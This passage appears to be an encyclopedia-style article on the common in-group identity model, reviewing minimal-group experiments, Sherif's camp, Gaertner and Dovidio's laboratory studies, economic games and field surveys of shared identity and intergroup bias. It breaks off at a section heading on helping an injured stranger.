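# The Common In-group Identity Model: Shared Identity, Bias Between Groups and Human-AI Teams

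## How the model explains bias between groups

The common in-group identity model is a theory in social psychology about how to reduce intergroup bias, the tendency to treat or rate members of one's own group better than members of other groups. Samuel Gaertner of the University of Delaware and John Dovidio, then at Colgate University, developed it from the late 1980s. The group a person identifies with is their in-group, and a group they see as other is an out-group. Gaertner and Dovidio start from the observation that people can change whom they count as in-group members. If members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, they should begin to favour each other as they had favoured members of their original groups. This change in how people see the groups is called recategorization. The larger group is a superordinate group, as a nation is to its regions, and the smaller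 groups inside it are subgroups.

Most of the model's ideas come from earlier work: experiments with deliberately trivial groups, two theories that grew out of those experiments, and a study of boys at a summer camp in 1954.

### Minimal-group experiments

Around 1970, many psychologists explained hostility between groups as the result of competition for scarce resources. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether people would discriminate without such competition. *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016) recounts that he planned to start with almost meaningless groups and add features until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before he had added any.

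The first participants were 64 Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*. The experimenters flashed dots on a screen, asked each boy to estimate the number, and told him he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another version, the groups were supposedly based on whether participants preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In fact the experimenters assigned the groups at random. Each participant then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between two other people whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not award money to himself. These were minimal groups, meaning that they had no history, their members did not interact as groups, and nobody gained in any obvious way by favouring one side.

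The booklets offered fixed pairs of amounts, so a participant's series of choices revealed a strategy. He could split the money evenly, get as much as possible for both groups together, get as much as possible for his own group, or make the gap between the groups as wide as possible. Otten gives an example of how the last two can conflict. One option gives 12 points to an in-group member and 11 to an out-group member, and another gives 11 and 9. The second option gives the in-group member one point less but widens the lead over the out-group member from one point to two.

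In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) reported that participants favoured their own group. Fairness also strongly influenced their choices, which popular accounts often leave out. But Tajfel and Turner (1979) reviewed several such experiments in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* and concluded that participants cared more about a wide gap between the groups than about a large absolute gain for their own. Participants also gave less to pairs of out-group members than to pairs of in-group members, even when giving more would have taken nothing from the in-group. They still favoured their own group when the experimenters openly assigned people to groups at random, so a belief that in-group members shared their taste or eyesight cannot explain the favouritism.

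One objection is that participants did what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions showed no common idea of the "right" way to behave, and that the few who guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. Tajfel also asked why a mere hint about groups should make people expect competition, when they could as easily have shared the money fairly or cooperated to get the most from the experimenters. His question shows that the behaviour needs explaining, but does not explain it. Participants may have been following a learned rule to favour their own group, or they may have expected other in-group members to favour them in return, in which case self-interest could explain their choices.

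The finding may also not apply equally to all people and outcomes. Pechar and Kranton (2016), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*, found that the published experiments relied heavily on white, middle-class, Western participants and on students. Otten cites a comparison in which Americans favoured minimal in-groups more than Japanese participants did. Tajfel and colleagues had reported favouritism in both rewards and penalties, but in later experiments the bias was unreliable when participants handed out punishments or assigned bad traits.

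### Social identity and self-categorization

Tajfel and his colleague John Turner built social identity theory to account for these results. Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they feel they belong to. Tajfel and Turner assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that group memberships carry good or bad associations, and that people judge their group's worth by comparing it with others. People will therefore look for comparisons that favor their own group. In the minimal-group experiments, money was the only basis for comparison, which would explain why participants gave up some of their own group's gains to widen its lead over the other group. Tajfel and Turner expected people to seek such an advantage only when they see the group as part of who they are, the situation allows a comparison that matters to them, and the other group seems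 worth comparing with.

Turner and others later developed self-categorization theory, which deals with how people come to see themselves as group members. People can think of themselves as unique individuals, as members of a small group, or as members of a wider group that contains it. The situation affects which of these is most prominent, and their feelings about other people change accordingly. Turner and his co-authors proposed that people tend to evaluate their own categories positively, and that how attractive someone seems therefore depends on whether they currently fall inside the in-group. For example, a colleague from a rival office may seem like an outsider at a budget meeting but like one of us at an industry conference. Gaertner and Dovidio hoped to use this flexibility in how people categorize one another.

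### Favouring "us" without disliking "them"

In 1979 Marilynn Brewer reviewed the minimal-group experiments and reached two conclusions that shaped the model. *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (Gaertner, Mann and colleagues, 1989) summarizes both. The first is that bias often raises people's view of the in-group and less often lowers their view of the out-group. The second is that when people are divided into groups, in-group members come to seem closer to the self, while out-group members seem about as distant as before.

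Suppose an office worker would rate any stranger 4 on a seven-point scale of liking. After the office is divided into two teams, the worker rates teammates 6 and still rates the other team 4. This two-point bias comes entirely from extra warmth towards teammates. If the worker now comes to see both teams as one group, the other team's rating should rise towards 6. If the worker stops thinking in terms of teams at all, teammates' ratings should fall back towards 4. Both changes remove the bias, but the office is friendlier after the first. Gaertner and colleagues tested this difference in a 1989 experiment.

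If the bias had consisted of dislike, with teammates rated 4 and the other team rated 2, there would be no extra favour for a shared identity to extend to the other team. Much of the model's explanation therefore depends on whether Brewer was right that bias is mainly favour towards one's own group, and on the settings in which that is true.

*The Psychology of Prejudice* (Brewer, 1999) gathers evidence from outside the laboratory, including a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa by Brewer and Donald Campbell. Almost all of the groups rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness, but how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it kept from others. This is good evidence that pride and aversion can vary separately. It does not show that aversion was absent, and a correlation across groups can miss a link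 among the individuals within them. Minimal-group bias is also weaker when people distribute harms instead of benefits, which suggests that they are readier to give their own group more than to harm the other.

The minimal-group results do not fully fit Brewer's reading. A participant who chooses 11 points for their own group and 9 for the other, over 12 and 11, gives up a point so that the other group gets less, which is hard to describe as simple generosity towards one's own group. Brewer also accepted that favour can turn into hostility, especially under threat or when a group treats its own customs as the moral standard for everyone. Brewer cites a study of Black South Africans in which stronger identification with the in-group went with more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English-speaking Whites or Whites in general. Brewer thought that many of the more virulent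 kinds of racism probably consist of out-group hatred. The reasoning behind the common in-group identity model therefore seems strongest for bias that consists of withheld favour, and weaker where one group fears or hates another.

### What Sherif's camp left open

Sherif's 1958 paper, *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, had already described a way to bring hostile groups together. His experiment took place at a specially arranged summer camp for boys of about eleven and twelve. The boys did not know one another beforehand, and Sherif had chosen them because they were well adjusted and had similar backgrounds. The researchers split them into two groups, then set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes for the winners. The boys called each other names, fought and raided cabins, until they wanted nothing to do with the other group.

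Sherif first tried contact alone. The groups ate and watched films together, but they used these occasions to insult each other. He then introduced "superordinate goals", which both groups badly wanted to reach and neither could reach alone. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film, and repair the only vehicle that could fetch their food. Hostility fell over the series of tasks. The share of friendship choices that went to the other side rose from almost none to 23 per cent in one group and reached 36 per cent in the other. The harshest ratings, such as that all of the others were "sneaky", fell from 21 to 1.5 per cent of ratings in one group and from 36.5 to 6 per cent in the other.

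These changes are large, but they come from two groups of boys who went through contact and cooperation in a fixed order. The experiment also left the mechanism unclear. Cooperation may work directly or by changing who counts as "us". Dovidio and Gaertner mention two direct routes in *Reducing Prejudice* (1999). People may bring their attitudes into line with their friendly behaviour, or they may associate the pleasure of success with those who shared in it. Sherif measured friendships and opinions of the other group, which don't show whether the boys had begun to think of the camp as one group. At the end, the two groups were still intact and most friendships were still within them.

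Tajfel and Turner thought that theories of group conflict like Sherif's had neglected group identification, treating it as little more than a by-product of conflict. Brewer went further, arguing that a common goal can worsen relations between groups that lack a common identity. People trust fellow in-group members more or less automatically. When they must depend on outsiders, the lack of that trust and the risk of exploitation become obvious. On this view, cooperation needs some sense of shared membership to go well, which makes it more important to know whether cooperation can create that sense.

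### The model as a causal chain

Gaertner and Dovidio propose that cooperation reduces bias at least partly by changing how people picture the groups. In their three-stage model, the conditions of contact influence how people picture everyone present, which in turn influences how they feel, think and act towards one another.

*Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, a 2009 chapter by Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, describes two ways to create a common identity. Suppose a company has just merged its billing and customer-support departments. A manager could draw attention to a membership they already share, such as working for the same company. Or the manager could give them something new in common, either a joint project that needs both departments or a shared fate, such as a bonus that everyone receives or nobody does. Dovidio and Gaertner's diagram of the model also includes similarity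 between the groups, norms of equal treatment, and people's experiences just before they meet.

A billing clerk at the first joint meeting might then see the room in any of four ways.

The clerk may have a one-group identity, which Dovidio and Gaertner label "We". The clerk then sees a single group, the new client-services office, in which the old departments no longer matter. Because support staff now seem like full colleagues, the clerk's attitude towards them should improve until it is close to the clerk's attitude towards people from billing.

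Or the clerk may see billing people and support people as two subgroups of one group, client services. This is usually called a dual identity, and its label is "Us + Them = We". The model allows for it because people often value their original group, and pressure to give it up can provoke them into defending it. Dovidio and Gaertner also expect a dual identity to help good feeling toward some members of a group extend to its other members. A clerk who likes these support workers, and still thinks of them as support workers, has a reason to think better of support staff at other branches.

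If the merger has changed only the organization's name, the clerk still sees two groups, "We" and "They", and the old bias should persist or grow.

Finally, the clerk may see separate individuals, "Me" and "You", each with their own habits and opinions, which is called decategorization. This should also reduce bias, but mainly by making the clerk favor their old billing colleagues less.

Seeing two groups as one should change people's feelings, beliefs and behaviour. A clerk who has come to see support staff as part of the same group might sympathize with a support worker having a bad week, stop assuming that support staff are careless with figures, and stay late to help clear their backlog. As reasons to expect these changes, Gaertner and colleagues cite earlier findings that people assume in-group members share their beliefs, which tends to make those members more likeable, and that people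 help in-group members more readily.

According to the model, contact reduces bias by changing how people picture the groups, so a drop in bias after a joint project is not enough to confirm it. Researchers also have to measure how people picture the groups and check whether bias fell most among those who moved furthest towards "We". Even then, the drop in bias could have caused the sense of shared identity. For example, a clerk who has come to like the support staff for other reasons may start to feel part of one office.

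Under the model, people still favour their own group, but that group now includes more people. Once billing and support staff see themselves as "us", they may start to see the sales department as "them". Sherif had met the same difficulty in an earlier camp, in 1949, where he united groups against a common enemy. The method worked, but he dropped it because he expected it to produce larger conflicts in the long run. The shared group could be widened further, but Brewer doubts that loyalty can extend indefinitely, because people want to be distinct as well as to belong, and a very large group satisfies only the wish to belong. Members of a shared group may also disagree about what it stands for. Billing staff, for example, may assume that a good client-services employee works the way billing always has.

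## Laboratory experiments with temporary groups

In their 1989 experiment, Gaertner and colleagues tested whether a one-group identity reduces bias by raising opinions of the out-group, and whether decategorization reduces it by lowering opinions of the in-group.

### The winter survival experiment

The researchers recruited 360 psychology students at the University of Delaware, half of them men and half women, and ran 60 sessions with six students of the same sex in each. Each session began with three students in one room and three in another, and neither trio knew that it would meet the other. The students had to imagine that their plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in mid-January and that they had salvaged ten items, including a gun, a newspaper and a can of shortening. Each student first ranked the items alone by their importance for survival. Each trio then chose a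 name for itself and had up to five minutes to agree on a single ranking.

The students then learned from recorded instructions that they would discuss the problem again with members of another group and could win money for a good solution. The researchers ran this second discussion in three ways, with 20 sessions of each.

| | Two groups | One group | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | One table, with each trio on its own side | One table, with members of the two trios in alternate seats | Six tables around the edge of the room, with everyone's back to the centre |
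| Names | Each trio kept its name | All six chose a new shared name | Each student chose a nickname |
| Task | The trios explained their rankings to each other, then each revised its own | All six agreed on one ranking | Each student explained a personal ranking, then revised it |
| How to qualify for a $10 lottery | Beat the other trio | Beat another group of six, supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus | Beat the other five students |
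| When students heard the result | At the end of the study | Before rating one another, and they always heard that they had won | At the end of the study |

Afterwards the students said whether the six of them had felt like one group, two groups or separate individuals. In every condition, most students reported the impression the researchers intended: 72 per cent in the one-group sessions, 80 per cent in the two-groups sessions and 68 per cent in the separate-individuals sessions. More than a quarter of the students in the one-group sessions did not report a shared identity, even though everything listed in the table for those sessions was meant to encourage one.

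The students also rated each of the others from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them and how honest, cooperative and valuable to the discussion they were. These are the averages of the four ratings. "In-group" always means the student's original trio.

| Condition | In-group rating | Out-group rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
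| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

Bias was 0.32 points lower in the one-group sessions than in the two-groups sessions. Higher ratings of the out-group account for 0.23 of those points, and slightly lower ratings of the in-group account for the other 0.09. When the researchers tested the four ratings together, only the rise for the out-group was statistically reliable.

In the separate-individuals sessions, ratings of the in-group were 0.41 points lower than in the two-group sessions, and ratings of the out-group were 0.19 points lower. Bias was therefore 0.22 points lower, but only because the in-group's ratings were reduced more. The researchers had not expected lower ratings of the out-group. One possible reason is that each student in these sessions was competing against the other five. Bias did not differ reliably between the one-group and separate-individuals sessions,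 but students in the one-group sessions thought better of everyone and described the discussion as friendlier and more trusting.

The four ratings do not all follow the same pattern as their average. The result for liking is almost exactly what the model predicts. Students in the one-group sessions liked the out-group 0.41 points more than students in the two-groups sessions did, and liked the in-group about the same. For cooperativeness, the difference was mostly in ratings of the in-group, which were 0.20 points lower in the one-group sessions, while ratings of the out-group were only 0.07 points higher. These differences in single ratings are small and the researchers did not test them individually, so they may not mean much.

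Students also said whom they would elect as leader if the emergency were real. In the one-group sessions, 44 per cent voted for someone from their original trio, compared with 62 per cent in the two-groups sessions and 65 per cent in the separate-individuals sessions. Some students voted for themselves, most often in the separate-individuals sessions. Without those voters, the figures are 37, 53 and 54 per cent. A student choosing at random among the other five would pick an in-group member 40 per cent of the time, so the one-group students showed essentially no bias, while the separate individuals showed as much as the students in two groups. Decategorization therefore reduced bias in students' opinions of one another but not in their choice of leader. The researchers suggested that the separate individuals had never seen the out-group members work in a group, and so had less idea how they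 would lead. They may also have expected a leader to favour his or her old trio.

### A package of changes

The three kinds of session differed in seating, names, task, rewards and when students heard good news. Any of these could have affected the ratings without changing how students saw the groups. Students in the one-group sessions had just heard that they had won, so they may have felt warmly towards everyone in the room. They had also worked with the out-group for a prize, while students in the two-groups sessions had competed against it for one. Sherif's explanation of what happened at his summer camp, that shared goals reduce hostility directly, would predict much the same result.

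Gaertner and colleagues knew this when they planned the experiment, so they also compared students within each condition, who had all had the same seating, task and reward. In the one-group sessions, students who felt more strongly that the six were one group showed less bias, but the correlation was weak (r = -0.18), accounting for only about 3 per cent of the variation in bias. This feeling correlated slightly more strongly with ratings of the out-group (r = 0.25) and not reliably with ratings of the in-group, as the model predicts. But the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a result in the expected direction, and they acknowledged that the analysis may overstate the number of independent observations. When they compared whole sessions instead of individual students, the correlation with bias in the one-group condition was larger (r = -0.39), though it came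 from only 20 sessions.

They also argued that a good mood from winning should have raised ratings of the in-group too, but those ratings did not rise. This argument is only partly convincing, because winning could have made students warmer towards everyone while their old trio lost its special status, and the two effects could have cancelled out for in-group members. The individual ratings give some evidence against the other explanation, that students valued the out-group mainly for helping them win a prize. If they had, its rating for cooperativeness should have risen a lot, but it rose less than the other three ratings.

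Earlier experiments provide better evidence because they changed fewer things at once. In a 1986 study by Gaertner and Dovidio, the two trios always cooperated and only the seating varied. Students in alternate seats felt more like one group than students who sat with their own trio, and showed less bias in their votes for a leader. The difference in how much they liked the two groups was only a tendency. Another team had groups cooperate in laboratory coats, and found more bias when each group wore its own colour than when everyone wore the same one. The coats probably affected bias by making the division between the groups more or less noticeable. Bias therefore seems to depend partly on how visible the groups are, even while they cooperate.

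### Separating shared identity from cooperation

A year later, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990), in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, again brought pairs of three-person groups together. They varied cooperation separately from whether the conditions encouraged people to see one group or two. When the pairs did not cooperate, bias was lower among those encouraged to see one group, so cooperation was not necessary to reduce bias. Among pairs that met as two groups, those that cooperated felt more like one group and showed less bias than those that did not.

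The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether cooperation had reduced bias by making people feel like one group. This analysis splits a treatment's effect into a part that runs through some measured change and a part that does not. In an invented example, cooperation lowers bias by 0.30 points in total. It also raises the feeling of being one group by 1 point, and among people who had the same treatment, each extra point of that feeling goes with 0.20 points less bias. The indirect effect is then 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 points, and the remaining 0.10 is the direct effect. The indirect effect would be zero if the feeling of being one group were unrelated to bias among people who had the same treatment. Gaertner and colleagues found that the way people pictured the groups did mediate the effect of cooperation on bias, and that picturing one group mainly made former out-group members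 more attractive, as in the 1989 study.

The analysis is a real test of the model, because finding no indirect effect would have been evidence against it. But it cannot establish whether feeling part of one group caused the liking or the reverse. Experimenters randomly assign who cooperates, but they do not assign how much each person then feels part of one group, so liking may have produced the feeling of unity. A very funny participant could also raise both in a session without either causing the other. The regression would show an indirect effect in either case.

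The sessions without cooperation are therefore more informative than the mediation analysis. In those sessions, the researchers tried to directly change how participants saw the groups, and bias changed too. The sessions with cooperation show that cooperation can change how participants see the groups. Together, the sessions give experimental support for both steps, from cooperation to perception and from perception to bias. However, an arrangement that makes people feel like one group may also affect them in other ways, for example by making the meeting more comfortable.

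Cooperation can reduce bias by creating a shared identity, but probably also in other ways. In an experiment published in 1999, Gaertner and colleagues distinguished two elements of cooperation, interacting with the other group and sharing its fate. Interaction reduced bias in how people rated one another and set off several processes that can reduce bias, including decategorization. Interacting while sharing a fate was associated with less bias in people's facial reactions to in-group and out-group members speaking.

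### Helping and sharing

Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues (1997), in *Extending the benefits of recategorization*, tested whether a shared identity changes what people do for one another as well as how they rate one another on a questionnaire. The experimenters first divided participants into "overestimators" and "underestimators", supposedly two personality types, and then encouraged them to see themselves as either one group or two, much as in the 1989 experiment. Each participant later sat alone and listened to a recording of a woman who had supposedly taken part earlier. She explained that illness had kept her from finishing an important project. The experimenters described her as either an overestimator or an underestimator, and participants could offer to put up posters to recruit volunteers for her project.

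In a later chapter, Dovidio and colleagues give the average number of posters that participants agreed to put up.

| Condition | For an in-group member | For an out-group member |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 4.83 | 2.25 |
| One group | 3.08 | 3.92 |

Participants who saw two groups offered more than twice as much help to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. This bias disappeared among those who saw one group, even though the woman on the tape had not been part of the meeting that created the shared identity. Average help was about 3.5 posters in both conditions, because help for the out-group rose by 1.67 posters while help for the in-group fell by 1.75. According to the model, former out-group members should rise to the standing that in-group members already have, but here in-group members also lost help. The result is therefore good evidence that a shared identity makes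 help more equal, but weaker evidence that it does so by extending in-group favour, and it fits the model less well than the 1989 ratings do.

Researchers have also studied shared identity in commons dilemmas, in which several people draw on a resource that will run out if they all take as much as they want. Kramer and Brewer published three such experiments in 1984, with a total of 172 students. In the first, students worked alone at a computer and believed that they were sharing a pool of points with five others. Some were told that the study compared young people with elderly people, which divided the group of six. Others were told that it compared people from their town with people from elsewhere, which put all six on the same side. In the third experiment, instead of using existing categories, the researchers gave group members either a shared fate or separate ones. Kramer and Brewer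 expected people to hold back most when they had the wider identity in mind and could see the resource running out. The results of all three experiments supported this, even when the basis for the shared identity was minimal.

A 2002 experiment by Wit and Kerr, which Dovidio and colleagues summarize, also included people who thought of themselves as individuals. The experimenter described participants as one group of six, two groups of three, or six individuals. Each participant then decided how much to give to a fund for all six. Those who thought of themselves as one group gave the most, those who thought of themselves as two groups gave the least, and the individuals were in between. This fits the model better than the poster results do, because a shared identity made people more generous than having no group identity, an effect beyond that of removing a division.

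### Whether a team label is enough

In both kinds of experiment, the researchers either did more than tell people which team they were on or measured generosity when a little of it may have required little sacrifice. Economists have asked whether a team label changes behaviour when people can keep money for themselves.

One common test is a public goods game, in which each player receives money and can keep it or put it into a team fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among the players. The team earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and still taking a share of the fund. Eckel and Grossman (2005), in *Managing diversity by creating team identity*, had teams play such a game repeatedly. They created new teams instead of using existing ones, so that everyone would know who was on which team, and strengthened some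 teams' identity in various ways. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, report that Eckel and Grossman concluded that a team label alone was not enough to overcome self-interest, but that activities such as solving problems together increased cooperation. Chen and Li also describe a 2007 study by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, who found no reliable difference in how often people cooperated with in-group and out-group members when the groups were close to minimal. Group membership did affect people's choices when the researchers made the groups more prominent.

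Chen and Li ran a larger experiment with 562 participants, most of them University of Michigan students. In the main version, the experimenters divided people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Members of each group then discussed two more paintings in an online chat, and everyone divided tokens between other people. Finally, participants played several short two-person games drawn from a set of 24, for money, and said what they would do with a partner from their own group and with one from the other. A control group played the games without hearing about any groups.

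From the choices of the player who moved second, Chen and Li estimated how much people cared about their partner's earnings. They assumed that a player tries to maximize

*w* × (partner's earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (own earnings).

A player with a *w* of zero cares only about their own money, and one with a negative *w* would pay to make the partner worse off. The estimates of *w* depend on whether the player earns more or less than the partner.

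| Player's position | In-group partner | No groups | Out-group partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning more than the partner | 0.474 | 0.427 | 0.323 |
| Earning less than the partner | -0.008 | -0.049 | -0.112 |

These weights imply that a player who is ahead and would stay ahead would give up a dollar if an in-group partner gained more than about $1.11. An out-group partner would have to gain more than about $2.10, and a partner in the control sessions more than about $1.34. Players were also about 19 percentage points more likely to reward an in-group partner for a kind move, and about 13 points less likely to punish one for an unkind move. The difference in punishment may depend on the game, since Chen and Li cite a bargaining experiment in which people punished unfair offers from in-group members more.

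The control sessions show how people treat one another when nobody has mentioned groups. For players who were ahead, about two thirds of the gap in how they treated in-group and out-group partners came from treating the out-group worse than in the control sessions, and one third from treating the in-group better. People also earned less with out-group partners than control participants did, but not reliably more with in-group partners. This goes against Brewer's view that bias is mainly extra favour towards the in-group. If dividing people mostly makes them less generous to outsiders, a shared identity may do little more than undo the division, and ignoring groups altogether might work nearly as well. The comparison is imperfect because the control participants went straight to the games, without first chatting with anyone or dividing tokens.

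To see what created the effect, Chen and Li removed parts of the procedure. The chat made people feel more attached to their group, by about one point on a ten-point scale, but it clearly changed behaviour in only one of the 24 games. In that game, 72 per cent of first movers who had chatted helped an in-group partner, compared with 31 per cent of those who had not. When the researchers removed both the chat and the token task, 56 per cent of participants treated in-group and out-group partners differently, compared with 39 per cent in the full version. Assigning people to groups at random worked as well as assigning them by their taste in paintings, but Chen and Li never removed the chat when they assigned groups at random, so they did not test whether a random label alone was enough.

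The cost of generosity probably helps explain why a label was enough here and not in the earlier studies. In a public goods game, every contribution costs the player money, while some of Chen and Li's games let players help or harm a partner for free. Expectations may matter too. In one experiment that Chen and Li describe, people cooperated more with in-group members when both players chose at the same time, but not when they moved first and believed that the partner would respond to their choice. This suggests they had favoured the in-group because they expected its members to favour them in return. People may therefore favour those who share their label when it costs them little, but the label may not be enough to make them give up much of their own money for the team.

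### Mixed-race teams

These experiments all used categories that meant little to participants beforehand. In *Self-Categorization With a Novel Mixed-Race Group Moderates Automatic Social and Racial Biases*, Jay Van Bavel and William Cunningham (2009) examined whether a new team could change reactions based on race, a category with a long history. They assigned participants to a team with both Black and White members and measured their automatic evaluations of faces, which are quick positive or negative reactions that people have little time to control. Participants reacted more positively to Black members of their own team than to Black members of the other team.

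The researchers also included faces that belonged to neither team. Comparisons with these faces suggested that the difference came from favouring the in-group, not from disliking the out-group. This supports Brewer's view but differs from what Chen and Li found with money. The two results could both be right, since people may warm to teammates in their first reactions and still become stingier towards outsiders when they have something to lose.

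Sharing a new team can evidently counteract racial bias towards teammates, even in reactions that people do not plan. But participants still reacted more positively to White faces than to Black faces among members of the other team and among people on neither team. In the model's terms, participants had come to include their Black teammates in "us", without seeing Black and White people in general as one group.

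### Limits of short-lived groups

With temporary groups, researchers can assign people at random and know that the groups had no earlier quarrel. But temporary groups also make it unusually easy to create a shared identity. The trios in the 1989 experiment had existed only for the length of a short task, so students had little to lose by giving up a trio name invented that same session. Members of a religious minority or a department facing a merger have much more to lose. Dovidio and colleagues accept that a common identity may be hard to maintain where people's surroundings keep reminding them of their separate groups. A laboratory session has no such reminders once the researchers have arranged the room.

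The students also showed little hostility toward the out-group. Even in the two-groups sessions, they rated it 5.31 out of 7 on average. The experiment therefore tested whether a shared identity can make people slightly warmer toward strangers they already regard well. It did not test whether a shared identity can reduce fear or hatred.

The one-group students also had a new rival, the other group of six that they believed they had beaten. The researchers did not ask what the students thought of that group. Some of the students' new unity may have depended on having someone to compete against, and some of their bias may have moved to the new rival.

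Most of these experiments measured their effects within the same session, so they give little evidence of how long a shared identity lasts. Chen and Li found that the share of choices in which participants treated in-group and out-group partners differently fell by about one percentage point with each game played, and they suspected that the effect of being put into groups wears off with time. If a new group identity can weaken during a session of about an hour, a new shared identity may weaken as quickly once people return to their original groups.

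## Surveys and field studies of existing groups

Before the common in-group identity model existed, researchers had evidence that working together can improve relations between groups with a real history. During the Second World War, the United States Army kept Black and White soldiers in separate units, but combat sometimes forced it to mix them. White soldiers who had fought alongside Black soldiers had more favourable racial attitudes than those who had not. White merchant seamen also had more favourable attitudes the more voyages they had made with Black crewmates. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami (2003), in *Intergroup Contact*, recount these findings as part of the history of the contact hypothesis, the idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice under certain conditions. Gordon Allport, who gave the hypothesis its best-known form in 1954, listed these conditions as equal status,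 cooperation, common goals and the support of authorities, law or custom. He also wrote that people of different ethnic groups who work side by side gain more if they regard themselves as part of a team.

Gaertner and Dovidio built their model around much the same idea. The wartime findings are not a test of it, because they cover attitudes but not whether soldiers or seamen had come to see themselves as one group.

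### A school, merged banks and stepfamilies

In the 1990s, Gaertner, Dovidio and their colleagues surveyed people in three kinds of existing group. Gaertner, Rust and colleagues (1994) surveyed more than 1,300 students at a multi-ethnic American high school. The students reported how far the school's ethnic groups had equal status, cooperated and mixed with one another. They also reported how far the school felt like one group, separate groups, different groups on the same team, or a collection of individuals. The researchers measured bias as the difference between students' feelings towards their own ethnic group and their feelings towards the others.

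Betty Bachman (1993) put similar questions to bank executives who had been through a merger, and asked how anxious they felt when dealing with people from the other bank. In *Achieving Stepfamily Harmony*, Brenda Banker and Gaertner (1998) surveyed college students whose households combined two families, and asked how harmonious life at home was.

In all three surveys, people who reported better conditions of contact were more likely to feel that their school, company or household was one group. Those who felt this more strongly reported less bias, less anxiety or more harmony, depending on the survey. The direct link between contact and these outcomes weakened once the researchers accounted for how people saw the groups. In the 2001 handbook chapter *Toward Reduction of Prejudice*, Brewer and Gaertner describe the surveys as converging support for the view that good contact works partly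 by creating a shared identity.

The agreement across such different settings is some evidence for the model, since a peculiarity of high schools could hardly explain the results in banks. But only the school survey measured bias itself. A student may find a stepfamily harmonious and still feel much closer to the parent and siblings they had before. The researchers also relied on people's own accounts of the conditions of contact. Someone in a cheerful mood might describe the cooperation, the sense of unity and the other group more favourably, and these answers would then be correlated even if none of them had influenced the others.

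The surveys also don't establish whether the shared identity or the good relations came first, and neither did the laboratory mediation analysis. A girl may come to think of her household as one family because she already gets on with her new stepbrother, or a happy marriage between the parents could produce both.

An invented example shows how the same answers can appear to support either order. Imagine a stepfamily survey with these correlations:

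- good contact and feeling like one family: 0.5
- feeling like one family and harmony: 0.4
- good contact and harmony: 0.3

If the researcher assumes that contact creates a shared identity, which then creates harmony, the standardized indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17. That is more than half of the total link of 0.3 between contact and harmony, which looks like good support for the model. If the researcher assumes instead that contact creates harmony, which then creates a shared identity, the indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.08, which is also positive and could be statistically reliable in a large sample. Both versions reproduce the three correlations exactly. The first indirect effect is larger, but this does not establish the order of events, because its size depends on the values of the correlations and on how well the researcher measured each variable.

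A better method is to survey the same people at least twice. Researchers can then check whether, among people who reported equal harmony in the autumn, those with a stronger shared identity at that time report more harmony in the spring. They can also check whether early harmony predicts later identity. Testing both directions is called a cross-lagged analysis. Banker followed stepfamilies for a 2002 doctoral dissertation, and the results supported the order that the model proposes. *We are still better than them* (Gleibs, Noack and Mummendey, 2010) applied a cross-lagged method to students' views during a university merger, to find out what predicts in-group favouritism and support for the merger. As the title suggests, people may still think their old institution superior after a formal merger.

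More recent evidence is mixed. Research published in August 2026 examined two shared identities in the United States, "person of color" and American, and found that how strongly people identified with these groups did not consistently predict their later attitudes. Even when an earlier answer does predict a later one, a third factor may have influenced both, so repeated surveys can rule out some explanations but cannot replace an experiment.

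Surveys are more useful for finding which conditions tend to accompany a shared identity. *Relative Importance of Contact Conditions in Explaining Prejudice Reduction* draws on three cohorts of high-school students and a sample from a middle school. The chance to get to know one another and needing one another to get something done most consistently predicted both lower prejudice and a sense of common identity. The relative importance of the conditions differed between racial and ethnic groups. Needing one another fits the model's emphasis on cooperation, but getting to know people as individuals is closer to decategorization, and it is hard to tell which of the two matters in schools where both are common.

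### Interviewers at a football stadium

Experiments outside the laboratory can show the direction of causation while still using groups that people care about. *Changing Interracial Evaluations and Behavior* (Nier, Gaertner and colleagues, 2001) reports one conducted before an American football game between the University of Delaware and a visiting university. Black and White interviewers approached fans outside the stadium and asked to interview them about their food preferences. The researchers chose fans whose clothes showed which university they supported, and varied whether the interviewer wore a hat from the same university or the other one. Dovidio and colleagues give the share of White fans who agreed to be interviewed.

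| Interviewer | Same university as the fan | Other university |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59% | 36% |
| White | 44% | 37% |

Sharing a university with a Black interviewer raised agreement by 23 percentage points. The 7-point difference for White interviewers was not statistically reliable. The researchers had planned to approach extra Black fans, but too few took part for a useful analysis, so the results cover only White fans' responses.

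White fans agreed about equally often to requests from Black and White interviewers who supported the other university (36 and 37 per cent), so there was no racial gap for a shared identity to close, although these figures are often cited as a case of shared identity overcoming racial bias. When the interviewer supported their own university, White fans helped Black interviewers more than White ones. The model predicts that former out-group members will be treated as well as the in-group, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would be treated better. White fans may have been particularly careful not to seem prejudiced against a Black supporter of their own team, though the experiment did not test this. The experiment does show that a sign of common membership can make people in a real crowd, unaware that they are in a study, more willing to do a small favour for someone of another race.

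### Who stops for an injured stranger

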